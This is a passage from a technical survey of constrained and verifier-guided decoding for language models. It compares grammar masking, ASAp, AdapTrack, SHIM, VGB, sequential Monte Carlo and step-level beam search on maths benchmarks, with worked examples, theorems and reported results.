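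ASAp can also converge very slowly. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can avoid it, so when there are very many possible errors, it is about as slow as rejection sampling. On the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 ASAp samples were further from the target distribution than samples drawn with masking.

**Markov chain sampling.** Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start with one masked output and revise it repeatedly. Each step keeps a prefix of random length, regenerates the rest with masking, and then decides whether to accept the new version. The simplest variant keeps nothing and starts again each time. Its rule is:

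chance of accepting = the smaller of 1 and (product of allowed shares in the new output / product in the current one)

A move from 00000 to any other string always succeeds, while a move back succeeds one time in 16. The string is valid at every step, and its distribution gets closer to the target each time.

They tested the method on fuzzing, where varied inputs help find bugs. Starting from 100 scripts generated by each method, a fuzzer reached 28.3 percent of the branches in SQLite's code with masking, 29.9 percent with ASAp and 33.7 percent with the best Markov chain variant after ten steps. Among the Markov chain variants, those closest to the target distribution reached slightly fewer branches. Matching the model's probabilities helps with fuzzing, but a closer match does not necessarily give more varied inputs.

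**Backtracking.** AdapTrack makes the same kind of estimates as ASAp but applies them to the output in progress. When the mask removes probability, the decoder recalculates how likely each earlier token should have been and randomly keeps or replaces it. In the PyTorch example, the probability of starting with `matrix` drops from 60.46 to 0.55 percent once `matrix_rank` is ruled out. The decoder keeps `matrix` with probability 0.55 / 60.46, or 0.9 percent, and otherwise replaces it with another token.

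In the five-bit example, the decoder starts with 0 half the time. As it detects that each of the next four bits must also be 0, it keeps the initial 0 with probability 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17 in turn. The chance of finishing 00000 is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17.

The table compares the methods on this example, where masking takes five runs of the network per output.

| Method | Guarantee | Chance of 00000 | Average network runs |
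|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | valid output | 50% | 5 |
| Rejection sampling | target distribution, but no time limit | 5.9% | 9.4 |
| ASAp, first output | valid output | 50% | 5 |
| ASAp, tenth output | valid output, target distribution in the limit | 6.0% | 5 |
| Markov chain, five restarts | valid output, closer to the target with each step | 6.9% | 30 |
| AdapTrack | valid output, correct relative probabilities among explored outputs | 5.9% | 5.9 |

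The example favors rejection sampling, since more than half of the model's strings are valid. It may also favor AdapTrack. In Li and colleagues' function-name tests, AdapTrack needed about 20 percent more network runs than masking with the old library and 60 percent more with the new one. But those outputs took only 5 to 15 runs each, and a long program offers many more chances to backtrack. Limiting each backtrack to between two and eight tokens preserved most of the benefit but removed the guarantee.

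### Learning the correction in advance

All of these repairs do extra work for each output or each new task. SHIM, the method in *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does most of this work once per grammar. It draws 1,000 unmasked outputs from the model and records whether each one was valid. It then trains a small classifier to predict validity from the parser's current state, the partly written word and the candidate token. This prediction is a learned value estimate. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by the estimate and rescales.

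The mask still guarantees valid output, but that output may not follow the target distribution. Two prefixes that leave the parser in the same state get the same estimate, even if the model would continue them very differently.

Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral 7B on 14 small grammars for logical formulas. They measured each method's distance from the target distribution by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.165 for masking, 0.351 for ASAp after at most 100 samples, and 0.038 for the simpler of SHIM's two full classifiers. An output took 3.0 seconds with masking, 16.6 with ASAp and 2.5 with SHIM. SHIM was faster than masking probably because its outputs were shorter. SHIM was closer to the target than masking on three of four database queries and further away on the other. For the full query grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes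 to produce one output.

The distance measure probably understates the distortion caused by masking. It compares only valid outputs that the model also produced without masking, so it ignores any probability that masking gives to strings the model would almost never write. SHIM also needs enough valid examples to learn from. At the SQLite task's rate, only about four of 1,000 unmasked outputs would be valid.

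**Speculative decoding.** Many services speed up generation by letting a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in a single run. The standard acceptance rule ensures that the output has exactly the large model's distribution. Nie and colleagues prove that adding a grammar mask gives the masked distribution, which can differ from the target distribution. The proof covers any speculative decoder that uses the standard rule, tracks the parser's state accurately, and uses no information from the grammar except which tokens are allowed next.

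The impossibility no longer holds if the decoder also has the value of each candidate prefix. For JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings, Nie and colleagues computed the values exactly and removed the distortion. But computing them is #P-hard in general, even for a model whose next-token probabilities don't depend on the tokens it has already generated. An easily computed substitute that looks one token ahead reduced the distortion for nested brackets but increased it for some JSON formats.

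**Training with the grammar in place.** *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model so that greedy decoding under a mask gives good results. The model writes several valid outputs for each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them on how probable they are given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from them. Training then makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely, without using any human-written answers.

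Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, this training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over greedy masking. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the score for turning English into written sign-language glosses rose from 61.1 to 75.4, while masked beam search with the original model reached 63.2. Beam search was still better at finding names in text, scoring 85.7 against the trained model's 78.7. Generation takes no more compute than greedy masking, but each new grammar requires new training. The method is not designed to sample from the original model's target distribution, so it suits users who want one good answer rather than faithful samples.

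### When the distortion does not matter

Nie and colleagues prove that masking is exact at a given step if and only if all allowed tokens have the same value there. This is why masking was exact for the grammar that accepts only 00000 and 11111, even though the model follows that grammar just one time in 16. Masking is also exact for a choice between two labels if the model is equally likely to finish the format correctly after either one.

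Masking is also nearly exact when the model rarely breaks the grammar. Masking never makes a valid output less likely, so the total variation distance from the target distribution is at most 1 − V(start). If 98 percent of unmasked outputs are valid, masking can shift the probability of any result by at most 2 percentage points from its target. Ye and colleagues prove that the possible distortion grows without limit as valid outputs become rarer. Describing the format in the prompt can therefore reduce both the risk of distortion and the number of samples that rejection sampling needs.

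The distortion doesn't matter to someone who needs only one valid string, as in the search problems of Botta and colleagues. Anyone else can check for it by drawing 100 outputs without the mask. If all of them are valid, the true rate of valid outputs is at least 97 percent with 95 percent confidence, and masking will cause little distortion. If many are invalid, masking may still be accurate, but the only way to confirm this is to compare the masked outputs with the target distribution.

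## Guiding generation with a learned estimate of success

Weighting each prefix by its value would remove the distortion that masking causes. Exact values are usually impractical to compute, so developers train a network to estimate them. An estimate that is a few percent off at each token can badly distort a long output, but the harm depends on the procedure that uses it.

### Training on sampled completions

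Developers sample complete outputs from the base model, run the verifier on each one, and label every prefix of an output with the final verdict. They then fit a network that makes this quantity as small as possible:

average of (estimate for the prefix − final verdict)²

The mean minimises average squared error, so if 30 of 100 completions of a prefix pass, the best prediction for that prefix is 0.3, which is also the natural estimate of its value. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough network, this procedure would give the exact value. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that in practice samples are limited, the network may be unable to represent the true value, and training may not find the best fit.

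Correct samples are scarcest where guidance would help most. In one experiment, the base model completed a prompt correctly 2.8 percent of the time, so 10,000 training completions contained only about 280 correct ones.

### Sequence-level and token-level density ratios

A density ratio is the probability of an output or token under the target distribution divided by its probability under the base model. The sequence-level ratio is the largest such ratio for any complete output. With an accept-or-reject verifier, it equals 1/V(start), which is also the average number of draws rejection sampling needs. The token-level ratio is the largest such ratio for any next token after any prefix.

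Rohatgi and colleagues use a small example in which the base model writes H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the verifier accepts outputs without a c. At each position, the target distribution raises the probability of a and of b from 1/3 to 1/2, so the token-level ratio is 3/2 and the sequence-level ratio is (3/2)^H. For 100 letters, rejection sampling would need about 4 × 10^17 complete outputs. A sampler with exact values can reject each c as it appears, so it needs to generate about 150 letters in total.

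The token-level ratio can be larger than the sequence-level ratio, although Rohatgi and colleagues state that it is always smaller. In the two-token tree from the beginning, the verifier accepts outputs that end in a. After a first a, the model generates another a only 1 percent of the time, but every accepted output that starts with a has a second a, so the token-level ratio is 100. The sequence-level ratio is 1/0.108, or 9.3. Guidance saves the most when success requires small changes to the probabilities of many tokens, as in the three-letter example, and less when it depends on one very unlikely token.

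### How small errors compound

In the three-letter example, a prefix without a c has the value (2/3)^(letters left). Suppose the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, and exact otherwise. A sampler that weights each possible next letter by this estimate then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2.

With ε = 0.1, that probability is 0.524. This is a small error, but the sampler repeats it at every position. The surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in their number grows only as √H. The total variation distance from the target distribution therefore grows in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum of 1.

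| Letters (H) | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, sampler | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

All these outputs pass the verifier, so counting accepted outputs would not reveal the problem. The error per letter would have to shrink as 1/√H to keep the distortion constant.

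Exact values avoid this because the intermediate values cancel along an output, whereas the faulty estimate leaves a factor at each step that never cancels. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not build up with length if the estimate is the exact value for some other verdict or reward, even a slightly wrong one. A network fitted by regression will not necessarily satisfy this condition.

### An estimate that is one token late

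In their next example, the estimate is delayed but has no bias. The base model writes H fair coin flips, and the target distribution multiplies an output's probability by e for every 1 it contains. Each bit should therefore be 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. The estimate for a prefix is the exact value of the same prefix without its last bit.

This estimate is always within a factor of 1.9 of the true value, but it is useless for choosing the next bit because a prefix gets the same estimate whether its last bit is 0 or 1. So the sampler chooses each bit uniformly at random, producing 50 percent 1s instead of 73 percent.

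The missing information is in the estimates for the next step, which show whether the bit the sampler just added was a good choice. A procedure that only moves forward can't use this information, because it can't go back and change that bit.

Such delays are plausible in real tasks, since a finished sentence or line of code is often easier to judge than half of one. Rohatgi and colleagues built a test in which a bad choice is very hard for a network to recognise immediately but becomes obvious one position later. For part of the training, the networks were accurate on the easy positions but not the hard ones, much as in the coin-flip example.

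### Beam search can fail with exact values

Beam search can also use value estimates, by keeping the prefixes with the highest estimates instead of the most probable ones. This can be a mistake even if the values are exact. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, here with H = 10, the base model writes ten random bits and the rewards are as follows.

| Output | Number of outputs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
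| First bit 0, last five bits 0 | 16 | 1 |
| First bit 1 | 512 | 1/16 |
| All others | 496 | 0 |

During the first five bits, any prefix that starts with 0 has a value of 1/32, the probability that the base model will write five closing zeros. Any prefix that starts with 1 has a value of 1/16, so beam search ranks it higher. Sixteen five-bit prefixes start with 1, enough to fill any beam of width 16 or less, and the search then ends with a reward of 1/16.

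Sampling from the target distribution, which here weights each output by its reward, does much better. The 16 best outputs have a total weight of 16 and the 512 mediocre ones 32, so a sample gets the full reward a third of the time. At least one of nine samples gets it 97 percent of the time. The width at which beam search is certain to fail doubles with every two extra bits, and for H = 100 it is about 560 trillion.

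The value averages reward over the completions the base model might generate, but a search for the highest reward should rank prefixes by the highest reward that any completion can achieve. If beam search used that ranking, a first bit of 0 would score 1 and a first bit of 1 would score 1/16, so even a beam of width 1 would find the full reward. With an accept-or-reject verifier, the highest achievable reward is an exact prefix verifier. Developers usually train a model to predict the value instead, because they can't learn the highest achievable reward by averaging sampled completions.

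Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search does better than sampling in some other cases. But learned estimates add errors of their own, and several research groups have found that guided beam search does poorly on real tasks. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that learned step verifiers can overrate unfinished answers and that heavy optimisation can exploit their mistakes. Its method accepts or redraws steps at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

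### VGB, a random walk that can delete tokens

The algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, moves around the tree of prefixes and can go backwards as well as forwards. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty output.
2. Give each possible next token a weight, equal to the base model's probability for it times the estimate for the prefix it would produce.
3. Give "delete the last token" a weight equal to the estimate for the current prefix. An empty output has nothing to delete, and a full-length output allows only deletion.
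4. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise, choose a move at random in proportion to the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Return the current text if it is complete, and otherwise start again.

Once an output is complete, the verifier's verdict replaces the estimate, so the walk never moves to an output the verifier rejects. With Botta and colleagues' backtracking, the user had to choose how often to go back and how far, whereas here the estimates determine both.

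If the estimates are exact, the weights of all the next tokens add up to the value of the current prefix, which is also the weight of deletion, so the walk goes forward and backward equally often. Deletion becomes more likely when the continuations look worse than the current prefix did. In the coin-flip example with the late estimate, ignoring steps in which the walk does nothing, its next move deletes a fresh 0 with probability 0.65 and a fresh 1 with probability 0.41. The walk can therefore use the late information that the forward-only sampler wasted.

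The walk tolerates errors because the weights for adding a token and for deleting it again both contain the same estimate, the one for the longer prefix. If that estimate is too high, the walk enters the prefix too often but also backs out of it too often. In the long run, the time the walk spends on a complete output is proportional to the base model's probability for that output times the verifier's verdict, which is exactly the target distribution among complete outputs.

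On the two-token tree, suppose the estimate for a is 0.02, twice its true value, and the estimate for b is correct. The output aa should make up 8.3 percent of accepted outputs, but a sampler that only moves forward returns it 15.4 percent of the time. VGB returns it 8.3 percent of the time if the walk is long enough. To save time in their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete output. On this tree, that shortcut would return aa 10.8 percent of the time, which removes most of the error, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

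### What the theorems guarantee

The walk generalises one that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform samples of them. The main theorem for VGB assumes that the verdict on complete outputs is exact and that the estimate for every unfinished prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, in either direction.

The required number of steps then grows as H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ), leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. After that many steps, the walk is at a complete output with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Conditional on this, the output's distribution is within total variation distance δ of the target. Larger errors in the estimates raise the bound on the number of steps, but they don't limit how close the distribution can get to the target. If the estimates may be off by a factor of 2, the bound is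 16 times as high as with exact estimates.

The H² arises because a walk that moves forward and backward equally often needs about H² moves to travel a distance of H. The walk may have to restart about H times before it ends on a complete output, so the total is closer to H³. A known adjustment brings the total back to H² by making the walk stay longer on complete outputs. For a 1,000-token answer, that is still on the order of a million steps, and the walk has to take them one after another.

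Few trained networks will estimate the value to within a fixed factor on every prefix. A second theorem requires only that the errors be small on average. At each length, the ratio of estimate to value and the ratio of value to estimate must both average at most 1 + ε over the target distribution. This theorem also doesn't require an exact final verdict, but the number of steps grows as H⁵ and the conclusion is much weaker. Except for outputs that together make up a share δ of the target distribution, VGB produces each output at most 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times less often than it should. With 32 tokens, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 61,000. The theorem rules out exponentially large errors, but it doesn't show that VGB's distribution is close to the target.

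Later papers apply the idea to other kinds of generator. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked tokens, where going back means masking a token again. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends it to continuous outputs such as images. According to that paper, verifier errors can slow the walk, and the sampling guarantees do not automatically cover search shortcuts.

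### Error measures that are not enough

Ordinary training gives none of these guarantees. It makes the squared error small on average over the base model's outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues show that several natural error measures are too weak to help.

A learned estimate of success can have a small average relative error over the base model's outputs and still be useless on the outputs that the target distribution favors. Suppose the base model writes 40 random bits, and the target distribution puts about half its probability on one output, 20 zeros followed by a secret 20-bit string. An estimate that is exact for the first 20 bits and ignores the secret afterwards has an average error of about one in a million, because the base model almost never writes 20 zeros. An algorithm that sees only this estimate must guess the secret, so it has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing that output.

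An estimate's absolute error is informative only when compared with the base model's overall chance of success, V(start). Suppose the verifier accepts only one secret 40-bit string. An estimate of zero for every prefix of up to 20 bits is never wrong by more than one in a million, but the search must then guess the first 20 bits without guidance, which takes about a million attempts. If the user knows V(start), it is enough for every estimate to be within ε × V(start) of the true value, provided the user adds ε × V(start) to each estimate. For a prompt that the base model completes 2.8 percent of the time, even ε = 1 would require every estimate to be within 2.8 percentage points of the true value.

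The **squared error in the logarithm of the value** can also be tiny, over both the base model's outputs and the target distribution, while the estimate contains almost no useful information. The proof covers algorithms that cannot see the true final reward. This kind of accuracy can be enough for a cautious rule that chooses among whole answers, but not for guiding generation over many tokens.

Whether standard training meets the assumptions of either theorem remains an open question, as Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge.

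### Experiments with VGB

With trained networks in the three-letter task, VGB came closer to the target distribution than the forward-only sampler, and its advantage grew as the length increased from 5 to 10 letters. The walk's length grew roughly as H² when the networks had plenty of training data, but could grow considerably faster when they had little. In the test where a bad choice became obvious only at the next position, VGB took less time to find a correct output once the networks were accurate at the easy positions, while the forward-only sampler still got each hard choice wrong about half the time.

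The bracket experiment used a small transformer trained on strings of 32 brackets, most of them square. Rohatgi and colleagues gave it a prompt of 16 round brackets and drew 3,000 completions with each method. In the table, "best of 8" means sampling eight candidates for the next piece of text from the base model and keeping the one with the highest estimate. The step counts include every candidate token.

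| Method | Correct | Distinct correct outputs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Forward-only sampler | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 4, one token at a time | 86.8% | 79 | 68 |
| Best of 8, one token at a time | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32, eight tokens at a time | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always taking the highest estimate can be slightly more accurate than VGB, but it keeps producing the same few strings. VGB's outputs were both accurate and varied. The version of VGB with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, gave nearly as much variety in a fifth as many steps.

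A second test compared the positions of the opening brackets in each sampler's outputs with those in correct outputs of the base model. It used 12 unusual prompts and the true verdict at the end. VGB's error averaged 0.25, against 0.39 for the forward-only sampler, and was lower on all 12 prompts. The faster version of VGB, which adds momentum, had about the same error as the forward-only sampler.

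Plain rejection sampling is a stronger baseline here because it has no distribution error. It took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB, so VGB used about a third fewer steps on these prompts but introduced some distortion. The base model completed each prompt correctly between 1 and 10 percent of the time, and the reduction in steps should be larger on harder prompts.

The results for code were mixed. Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote tests for the same kind of Python list function that Botta and colleagues used, again with the true verdict at the end. VGB matched the correct distribution of list lengths better than the forward-only sampler, with an error of 70 against 92, a gap of about two standard errors. The forward-only sampler was slightly better on the types of object in the lists, but the difference was within the margin of error. The share of distinct test cases was nearly the same,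 at 37.4 and 37.0 percent.

VGB's advantage also depended on the network's input. VGB produced correct test cases more often than the forward-only sampler when the input was the base model's internal activity averaged over all the tokens so far, but not when it was the activity at the latest token alone. Perhaps the latest token's activity mostly reflects recent text, so an estimate based on it contains little evidence of earlier mistakes.

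Even without a trained network, VGB can undo some of the damage that masking causes. Rohatgi and colleagues prompted the same model to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", and it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. They used a crude estimate of success that was multiplied by a constant between 0.1 and 0.5 for each token still to be generated. The constant doesn't affect masking, but in VGB it controls how often the walk deletes tokens. Across a broad range of constants, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from masking.

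### Sequential Monte Carlo

VGB revises one output at a time, so extra processors do little to speed it up. Sequential Monte Carlo develops many outputs side by side. It has long been a standard method in statistics and robotics, and Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse how well it works with imperfect value estimates. The method keeps N prefixes, known as particles:

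1. Start with N empty outputs.
2. Extend each one with a token, or a block of tokens, sampled from the base model.
3. Weight each extended prefix by its new estimate divided by its estimate before the extension.
4. Draw N prefixes from this set at random, in proportion to the weights and with repeats allowed. Poor prefixes tend to vanish and good ones to multiply.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are complete, then return one of them.

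This resembles beam search, except that it chooses prefixes at random according to their weights instead of strictly ranking them. In the ten-bit example, beam search threw away every prefix that started with 0. Here, those prefixes get half the weight of the others, so about a third of the particles would start with 0, which matches their share of the target distribution.

Golowich and colleagues prove the following bound, given exact verdicts on complete outputs:

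total variation distance from the target ≤ √(H² × C × (χ² + 1) / N)

The first condition is that the token-level density ratio is never more than C. If the target distribution depends on tokens that the base model rarely writes, few particles will contain them. The second condition limits the error of the estimate, which χ² measures at each length:

χ² = (average of estimate / value) × (average of value / estimate) − 1

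Both averages are over the target distribution, and χ² is zero when the estimate is exact. VGB's average-case theorem also assumes that these two averages are bounded. With that assumption, a bounded token-level ratio, and exact final verdicts, sequential Monte Carlo can come arbitrarily close to the target distribution, whereas VGB's theorem guarantees only that no typical output becomes too rare. Sequential Monte Carlo also advances its particles in parallel, so it takes about H rounds instead of VGB's H² consecutive steps.

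The guarantee requires many particles. For 32 coin flips with the late estimate, C is 1.46 and χ² is 0.21, so guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 takes about 180,000 particles by the formula. With 32 particles, a typical number in experiments, the bound is 7.5, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. If the estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth for every prefix, a version that sometimes discards the whole run and restarts needs a number of particles proportional to H instead of H².

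### Why several particles are necessary

Standard sequential Monte Carlo distorts the distribution even when the estimates are exact. In an example from Golowich and colleagues, the base model writes fair coin flips and each 1 doubles an output's weight, so each bit should be 1 with probability 2/3, or about 67 percent. A single particle always survives resampling, whatever its weight, so its bits are 1 only 50 percent of the time. The share rises to 58 percent with two particles and 63 percent with four. The remaining bias affects every bit and adds up over the output, so the method needs at least on the order of √H particles, although a forward-only sampler with exact values needs just one.

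To fix this, they accept or reject each extension separately, with a probability proportional to its weight, until N have been accepted. An extension's chance of being accepted no longer depends on the other particles. With one particle, this version is the same as the forward-only sampler, so it is exact when the estimates are exact.

When the estimates are wrong, methods of this kind need more particles for longer outputs to guarantee accurate sampling. Golowich and colleagues call a method myopic if it keeps at most N prefixes at each length and chooses them without using the estimates for longer ones. They construct cases in which the token-level ratio is at most 2 and every estimate is within a factor of e³, about 20, of the truth. If the output length H is large enough, any myopic method with at most log H / (4 log log H) particles fails on some of these cases, returning outputs from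 a certain set with probability less than H^(−1/5) even though that set makes up at least half of the target distribution.

The construction builds on the late estimate. With one particle, a delay of a single step is enough, because the method has to choose each bit before any information about it arrives. For more particles, the outputs consist of long blocks, and the information about a block's first bit arrives only at the block's end. The method can give all its particles the same first bit, which is wrong half the time, or split them between 0 and 1. If it splits them, each group is smaller and still has to get through the middle of the block, which contains the hard case for one particle fewer.

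The bound grows extremely slowly. For outputs of a million tokens it is 1.3 particles, so it is no obstacle in practice. It does show that the number of particles needed must depend on output length unless the method looks ahead. No one has yet closed the gap between this bound and the thousands of particles in the positive result.

VGB is closely related to sequential Monte Carlo. Golowich and colleagues prove that the prefixes VGB visits have the same distribution as the particles in a variant of sequential Monte Carlo in which each particle independently has a random number of children. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) describes VGB differently, as a special case of a random process that can rewind to earlier states.

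### Tests of sequential Monte Carlo

Golowich and colleagues tested the theory on a task with known values, using one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with two prompts. The model's outputs for the first prompt served as the base distribution and its outputs for the second as the target, so the exact value of a prefix was the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. This let them add a controlled amount of error to the estimate. Across 50 such estimates, with 32 particles and 64 tokens, the estimate's error and the sampler's error had a correlation of 0.81. The sampling error also tended to be larger when the base model's next-token probabilities were further from the target's, as the theorem implies.

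They next tested mathematics problems, using a small Qwen2.5 model to generate answers and a separate 7-billion-parameter model to estimate value. They ran each method 100 times per problem on Math500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, and results were similar on the harder AIME competition problems. Earlier studies had reported only averages, which could have hidden large losses on some problems. Both methods produced the same number of outputs but used different amounts of computation, because sequential Monte Carlo called the large value model after every block of 64 tokens (128 on AIME), while best-of-N needs it only once per finished answer.

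More accurate estimates did not predict a higher share of correct answers. On ten of the Math500 problems, Golowich and colleagues made the estimates sharper or flatter and measured χ². Larger values of χ² often went with a higher share of correct answers, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. They suspect that sharper estimates remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also some correct ones. Losing whole families of correct solutions makes χ² very large, because the samples no longer represent the target distribution, but a user who wants one right answer needs only one correct solution to survive.

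## Step-by-step beam search on mathematics problems

Sequential Monte Carlo leaves some of its choices to chance, but many searches for solutions to mathematics problems simply keep whatever scores highest. Step-level beam search is the standard example. Each move adds a whole line of working instead of a token. With a beam width of 4 and eight candidates per prefix, it works as follows:

1. The base model writes 32 possible first lines.
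2. A learned verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best four.
3. The base model writes eight possible next lines for each of the four, which again makes 32 candidates.
4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 until all four solutions are complete.

### Two verifiers for unfinished solutions

One kind of verifier, the learned value estimate, predicts whether the base model will reach the right answer from a given prefix. The other kind, the process reward model, judges whether the latest step is correct. They can disagree because a correct step, such as a true but useless remark, may bring the solution no closer, while an incorrect step may do little harm if the base model usually recovers from it.

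In practice the difference is often smaller. People can label steps by hand, but one early process reward model needed 800,000 such labels (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*). For Math-Shepherd, a public dataset, a model instead completes the solution several times from each step, and the step's score depends on how many completions reach the known answer. This score estimates the prefix's value, so a process reward model trained on it partly learns to predict success.

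### A lead that disappears with more samples

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested both verifiers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Their base models were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, which they first trained to write solutions step by step. They compared guided search at widths up to 32 with repeated sampling, which draws the same number of complete solutions independently. They measured the solve rate, the share of problems for which at least one solution had the right final answer.

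With a single sample, guided search was well ahead of repeated sampling, by more than 20 points on GSM8K with the process reward model. It then improved more slowly as samples were added. At 32 samples on GSM8K, it trailed repeated sampling by about 10 points with the value estimate and 5 with the process reward model. On MATH, it trailed by about 20 points with the value estimate and nearly 30 with the process reward model, and repeated sampling had overtaken search with the value estimate by the fourth sample. Giving the verifier more candidates at a fixed width did not help and sometimes lowered the solve rate.

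The table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath as the base model. For each "unseen" row, Yu and colleagues left that row's level out of the training data.

| Problems | Value estimate, 1 sample | Value estimate, 32 samples | Process reward model, 1 sample | Process reward model, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
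| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unseen | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unseen | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At 32 samples, guided search fell furthest behind on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare and it is supposed to help most. Some of this pattern may come from the measure, because easy problems that both methods solve leave little room for a gap. The drop on unseen levels is clear for the value estimate but only 1 to 2 points for the process reward model, which was already far behind.

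### Discarding every workable path

A guided search can fail because the base model never writes a good next step, or because the verifier discards the good ones. To separate the two causes, Yu and colleagues examined searches that used the value estimate and a beam width of 8, with 64 candidates per step. They completed each candidate several times and called it workable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches, depending on the model and the problems, the search had workable candidates at some step but kept none of them.

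These shares are rough estimates, since Yu and colleagues drew only 16 completions per candidate on MATH and 4 on GSM8K. If the base model succeeds from a prefix 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one completion succeeds is only 56 percent with 16 completions and 19 percent with 4. Conversely, a hopeless prefix counts as workable if one completion reaches the right answer by luck.

Even a small risk per step adds up, because the search can't recover a path it has dropped. If each selection keeps at least one workable path 97 percent of the time, one remains after ten selections (the step limit on GSM8K) 74 percent of the time and after thirty (the limit on MATH) 40 percent of the time. The search most often lost every workable path when few of the candidates were workable, as is typical of hard problems.

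### Counting solutions or counting computation

Yu and colleagues compared guided search with independent sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions. Guided search generated eight candidates for every step it kept, so 32 guided solutions took roughly as much generated text as 256 independent ones, plus the verifier's computation. At equal computation, guided search would have been further behind independent sampling.

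Guided beam search's early lead also looks weaker when both methods generate the same amount of text. A second paper by the same team, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), reports results for Mistral 7B on GSM8K. One guided solution was correct on 75.4 percent of problems, compared with 52.9 percent for one ordinary sample. But one guided solution takes about as much text as eight ordinary samples, and at least one of those eight was correct on 84.7 percent of problems.

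Someone who must submit a single answer still has to pick the right one of the eight. The natural alternative to guided search is then best-of-N with the same verifier. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the two on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its companion process reward model. Best-of-8 gave the right answer 72.7 percent of the time. Beam search with width 4 and six candidates per prefix was right 71.8 or 71.9 percent of the time, depending on how it combined the step scores. The difference could be chance, but beam search generated about 2.5 times as many tokens.

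The verifier was less reliable at the earlier steps of a solution, where beam search depends on it most. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N avoids the less reliable scores because it scores only finished solutions.

Best-first search did much worse, getting 46.0 percent of answers right. It reached a finished solution only about half the time, even though it generated eight times as many tokens as best-of-8. The usual guarantee of best-first search does not apply because a process reward model's scores can rise along a path, and the search can keep returning to short prefixes that look promising.

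### Where beam search did better

Beam search has done better in other experiments. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that the best way to use extra computation depends heavily on the question's difficulty. Snell's lecture slides, *Scaling TestTime Compute*, report that beam search was the best method at small compute budgets and about level with best-of-N at large ones. They also report that it beat best-of-N on questions of medium and high difficulty, but that no method did well on the hardest.

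On easy questions, beam search showed signs of over-optimisation, finding solutions that the verifier rated too highly. A base model usually answers an easy question correctly at the first attempt, so searching for higher scores can improve accuracy only slightly and can select a wrong solution that the verifier overrates.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Yu and colleagues, who found the largest deficits on hard problems, because the two comparisons measure different things. Best-of-N returns one answer, and on a hard problem there may be no good solution to pick. Repeated sampling counts as successful if any of its 32 answers is correct, however poorly a verifier would rank that answer.

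### How a larger pool misleads the verifier

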